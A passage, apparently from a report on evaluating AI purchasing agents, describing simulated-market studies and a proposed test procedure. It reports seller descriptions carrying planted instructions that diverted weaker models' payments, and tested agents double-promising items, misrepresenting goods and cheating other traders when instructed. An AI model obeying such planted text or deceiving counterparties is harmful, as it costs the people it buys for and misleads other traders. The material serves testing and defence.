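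The agents in this market didn't learn from earlier deals. If the businesses had learned, they could have exploited the preference for first proposals by replying before they had worked out their best offer. They could also have learned which lies work. Some businesses' descriptions contained fake instructions to the customer's agent, and these instructions often made several weaker models send every payment to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. A business that can try many descriptions and keep the most effective one is more likely to find such a weakness than a test with a fixed list.

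*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market that lasts longer and keeps a history. Its 100 agents sell second-hand goods to one another, with starting stock from a public sample of eBay listings. The agents list items, bargain, arrange deliveries and rate one another, and the simulator records each item's owner and condition. Three such markets, each using a different model, ran for 30 simulated days.

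The researchers then saved each market and copied it. In every copy, they switched the same 20 agents to the model being tested and left the other 80 on the old one. The 20 agents kept their stock, goals and history, and the market continued for another seven days. There were 45 runs in total, covering five tested models and three sets of instructions. The method resembles a test that replays the start of a recorded negotiation and then continues live, but it restores a whole market instead of one conversation.

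All five tested models sometimes tried to promise one item to several buyers under ordinary instructions, which told agents to list only what they owned and describe it truthfully. They made 71 such attempts in total, and 107 when they also had sales and purchase targets with deadlines. A test with one buyer can't reveal this failure, because each promise looks reasonable on its own.

Sellers could mislead the purchasing agent when it buys. Among completed purchases by the tested agents, the share involving an item that the seller had overstated, didn't own or had promised to someone else was 14% under ordinary instructions and 19% with targets and deadlines. The difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance after correction for the number of comparisons. The share rose by about ten percentage points in two of the markets and didn't rise in the third, so a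 test in only one market could have been misleading.

In the third set of runs, the researchers told the tested agents to cheat other traders. Of the deals sellers agreed to, the share that went through even though the item was missing or its condition was overstated rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 13.9% to 55.5%, but for GPT-5.5 only from 13.1% to 16.2%. The overall completion rate fell only from 86% to 83%, so a score based on completed deals would not have shown most of the cheating.

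Average earnings rose from $20 to $33 per tested agent per week under instructions to cheat, but this increase depended on a rule in the simulator. When buyers inspected an item, they saw a quality value that nearly always agreed with the seller's claim, whatever the item's true quality. Wang, Shi and colleagues recalculated the results on the assumption that inspections reveal the truth and buyers then refuse bad items. Earnings were then $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under instructions to cheat. Sellers that could learn in the original market might learn to cheat simply because its inspections didn't work.

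The researchers ran each combination of market, model and instructions only once. The reported margins of error reflect the choice of the 20 agents, but not how differently the same market might develop in a second run. When the researchers repeated individual decisions with identical inputs, 4–8% of the actions changed, and in a market one changed action can affect everyone who trades later.

### A market that stalls

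Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, found that agents that were only trying to get good prices failed as a group. They repeated a classic 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, with language models in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers trade one kind of good. Each buyer has a highest acceptable price and each seller a lowest one. These limits range from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. In each turn, one randomly chosen trader can improve on their own side's best current offer or accept the other side's. A round lasts at most 300 turns.

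If the traders with the most to gain all trade, there are six deals at around $2.00, and buyers and sellers together gain $7.50. Markets of GPT-5.4 agents achieved only 36–67% of that gain, depending on the round, compared with 79–91% for GPT-5.4-mini and 58–83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the last round, prices in the GPT-5.4-mini market were still about three times as far from $2.00 as in Smith's experiment with people.

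GPT-5.4 agents usually improved an offer by one cent and waited for the gap between the best bid and the best asking price to close almost completely. This protects the agent's profit on each deal, but many rounds ended before the market could complete six deals. A test with one buyer and one seller would probably have missed the problem, because with 300 turns for a single deal, one-cent steps can close a gap of up to $3.

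Struski and colleagues acknowledge that a longer round might have allowed more deals. All the traders in each market also used the same model, so the results don't show what happens when one cautious agent joins a varied market. A company might still create a similar market by accident if its purchasing agent and most of its sellers' agents run on the same model.

### A test procedure for the purchasing agent

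These tests cost more than ordinary replay, so the developer can save them for versions that have already passed the other checks.

1. Test with unfamiliar sellers. Keep at least two seller models, with separately written instructions, away from everyone who works on the agent. Compare the price and success rate with each of them to the results with the usual simulated sellers. Once someone has used a seller to improve the agent, that seller is no longer unfamiliar.
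2. Let sellers learn. Give each seller a record of its past deals and profits, and run 20 rounds of orders without changing the agent. Then run the same rounds with sellers whose records the developer erases after every order. If prices rise only in the first set, learning is the likely cause. The sellers don't all have to be language models. A short program could refuse zero to five times on successive orders and then repeat whatever earned most, which would expose the 5% rule within six orders.
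3. Mix the population. Save a market in which the current agent does the buying, as in BazaarBench, and give the new version 5%, 50% and then all of the orders. Sellers have little reason to adapt to an agent that places one order in 20, so good results at 5% may not last after a full release. Include honest and dishonest sellers, and some that respond much faster than others.
4. Run several copies of the agent together. Have them compete for limited stock, negotiate with the same seller, and draw on the same department's budget. Check whether sellers can use one copy's offer to raise the price for another.
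5. Measure results for the whole group. Record the company's total spending, the share of requests it fills, and whether the goods exist. An entry in the order database isn't enough, because a seller can confirm headsets that it has already promised to someone else. Also record how other buyers fare, since the agent might do well only by leaving them with nothing.

The developer should treat each complete market run as one observation, because the same sellers learn from all of its orders. Suppose the average price varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of $15. By the rule of thumb for repeated runs, detecting a $10 difference between two versions takes 16 × (15/10)² = 36 runs of each. The BazaarBench continuations took about 6,200 calls to language models per run. At that size, the comparison would need about 224,000 calls for each version. Most teams will have to use these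 tests to look for large faults and rely on ordinary paired tests for small differences in price.

The steps also help locate a problem. If the agent does badly with unfamiliar sellers from the first round, the developer has probably fitted it too closely to the old simulator. If it starts well but prices then climb, sellers have found a pattern in its behavior. If it does well alone but badly alongside its copies, the copies need to share information about stock and offers.

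### What a simulated market can still establish

These markets are themselves simulations, so the procedure arguably replaces one artificial test with another that takes more resources to run. Simulated sellers may learn faster than real sellers' agents, or learn different things. Simulated customers already differ from people in a single conversation, and in a market these errors recur over many rounds. No one has checked any of these markets against live use the way OpenAI checked Deployment Simulation.

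Some findings hold even if the simulated sellers are unrealistic. If a program gets an offer of $1,042 by refusing three times, the fault is in the agent's rule, and any real seller could exploit it. Passing the same test is weaker evidence, because it shows only that these sellers exposed no fault in 20 rounds.

Testers can also use simulated markets to compare versions of an agent or rules of a market from the same starting point, which a live market never allows. The comparison is only as reliable as the simulator's rules, as the faulty inspections in BazaarBench showed. Simulated markets mostly can't show how often something will happen in live use, so Wang, Shi and colleagues warn against reading their results as estimates of fraud on a real platform.

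There is some evidence that the direction of an effect can carry over between simulated and human buyers. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a shop where only sellers know the quality of their goods before a sale. The agents remember earlier rounds, and buyers can see sellers' ratings. In some markets, a seller can also attach a deposit to a claim about quality, which it loses if a buyer successfully challenges the claim. The seller's profit on one item is:

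profit = price − cost of the item − deposit, if a challenge succeeds

For example, suppose a good headset sells for $49 and costs the seller $40, while a poor one costs the seller $25. Selling a poor headset as a good one raises the profit from $9 to $24. If the seller forfeits a $30 deposit after a successful challenge, the $24 profit becomes a $6 loss.

Lei and colleagues found that sellers misrepresented quality when ratings were the only restraint, and did so less when deposits were available. An earlier experiment with human buyers had found both effects. The match is encouraging, but language models played the sellers in both studies, so it mainly supports the use of simulated buyers. It also concerns the direction of the effects, not their size, and the purchasing company needs to know how much more it will pay.

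A better check would compare the same agent in a simulated business and a real one. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench and Anthropic's Project Vend come closest. Vending-Bench measures how well an agent runs a simulated vending business over a long period. In Project Vend, Claude ran a small shop for staff in Anthropic's office. Real customers could bargain with Claude and make strange requests, while a demand formula sets the simulated customers' purchases. The two projects also didn't use the same model version, tools or stock, so a difference in profit can't be attributed to the simulation alone.

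For a cleaner comparison, the purchasing company could run one version of the agent with a small group of consenting sellers for several weeks, while also running it with simulated copies of those sellers, using the same orders, stock and opening prices. If prices rose by 2% in the simulation and 8% in the live trial, the company would know that its simulated sellers learn too little.
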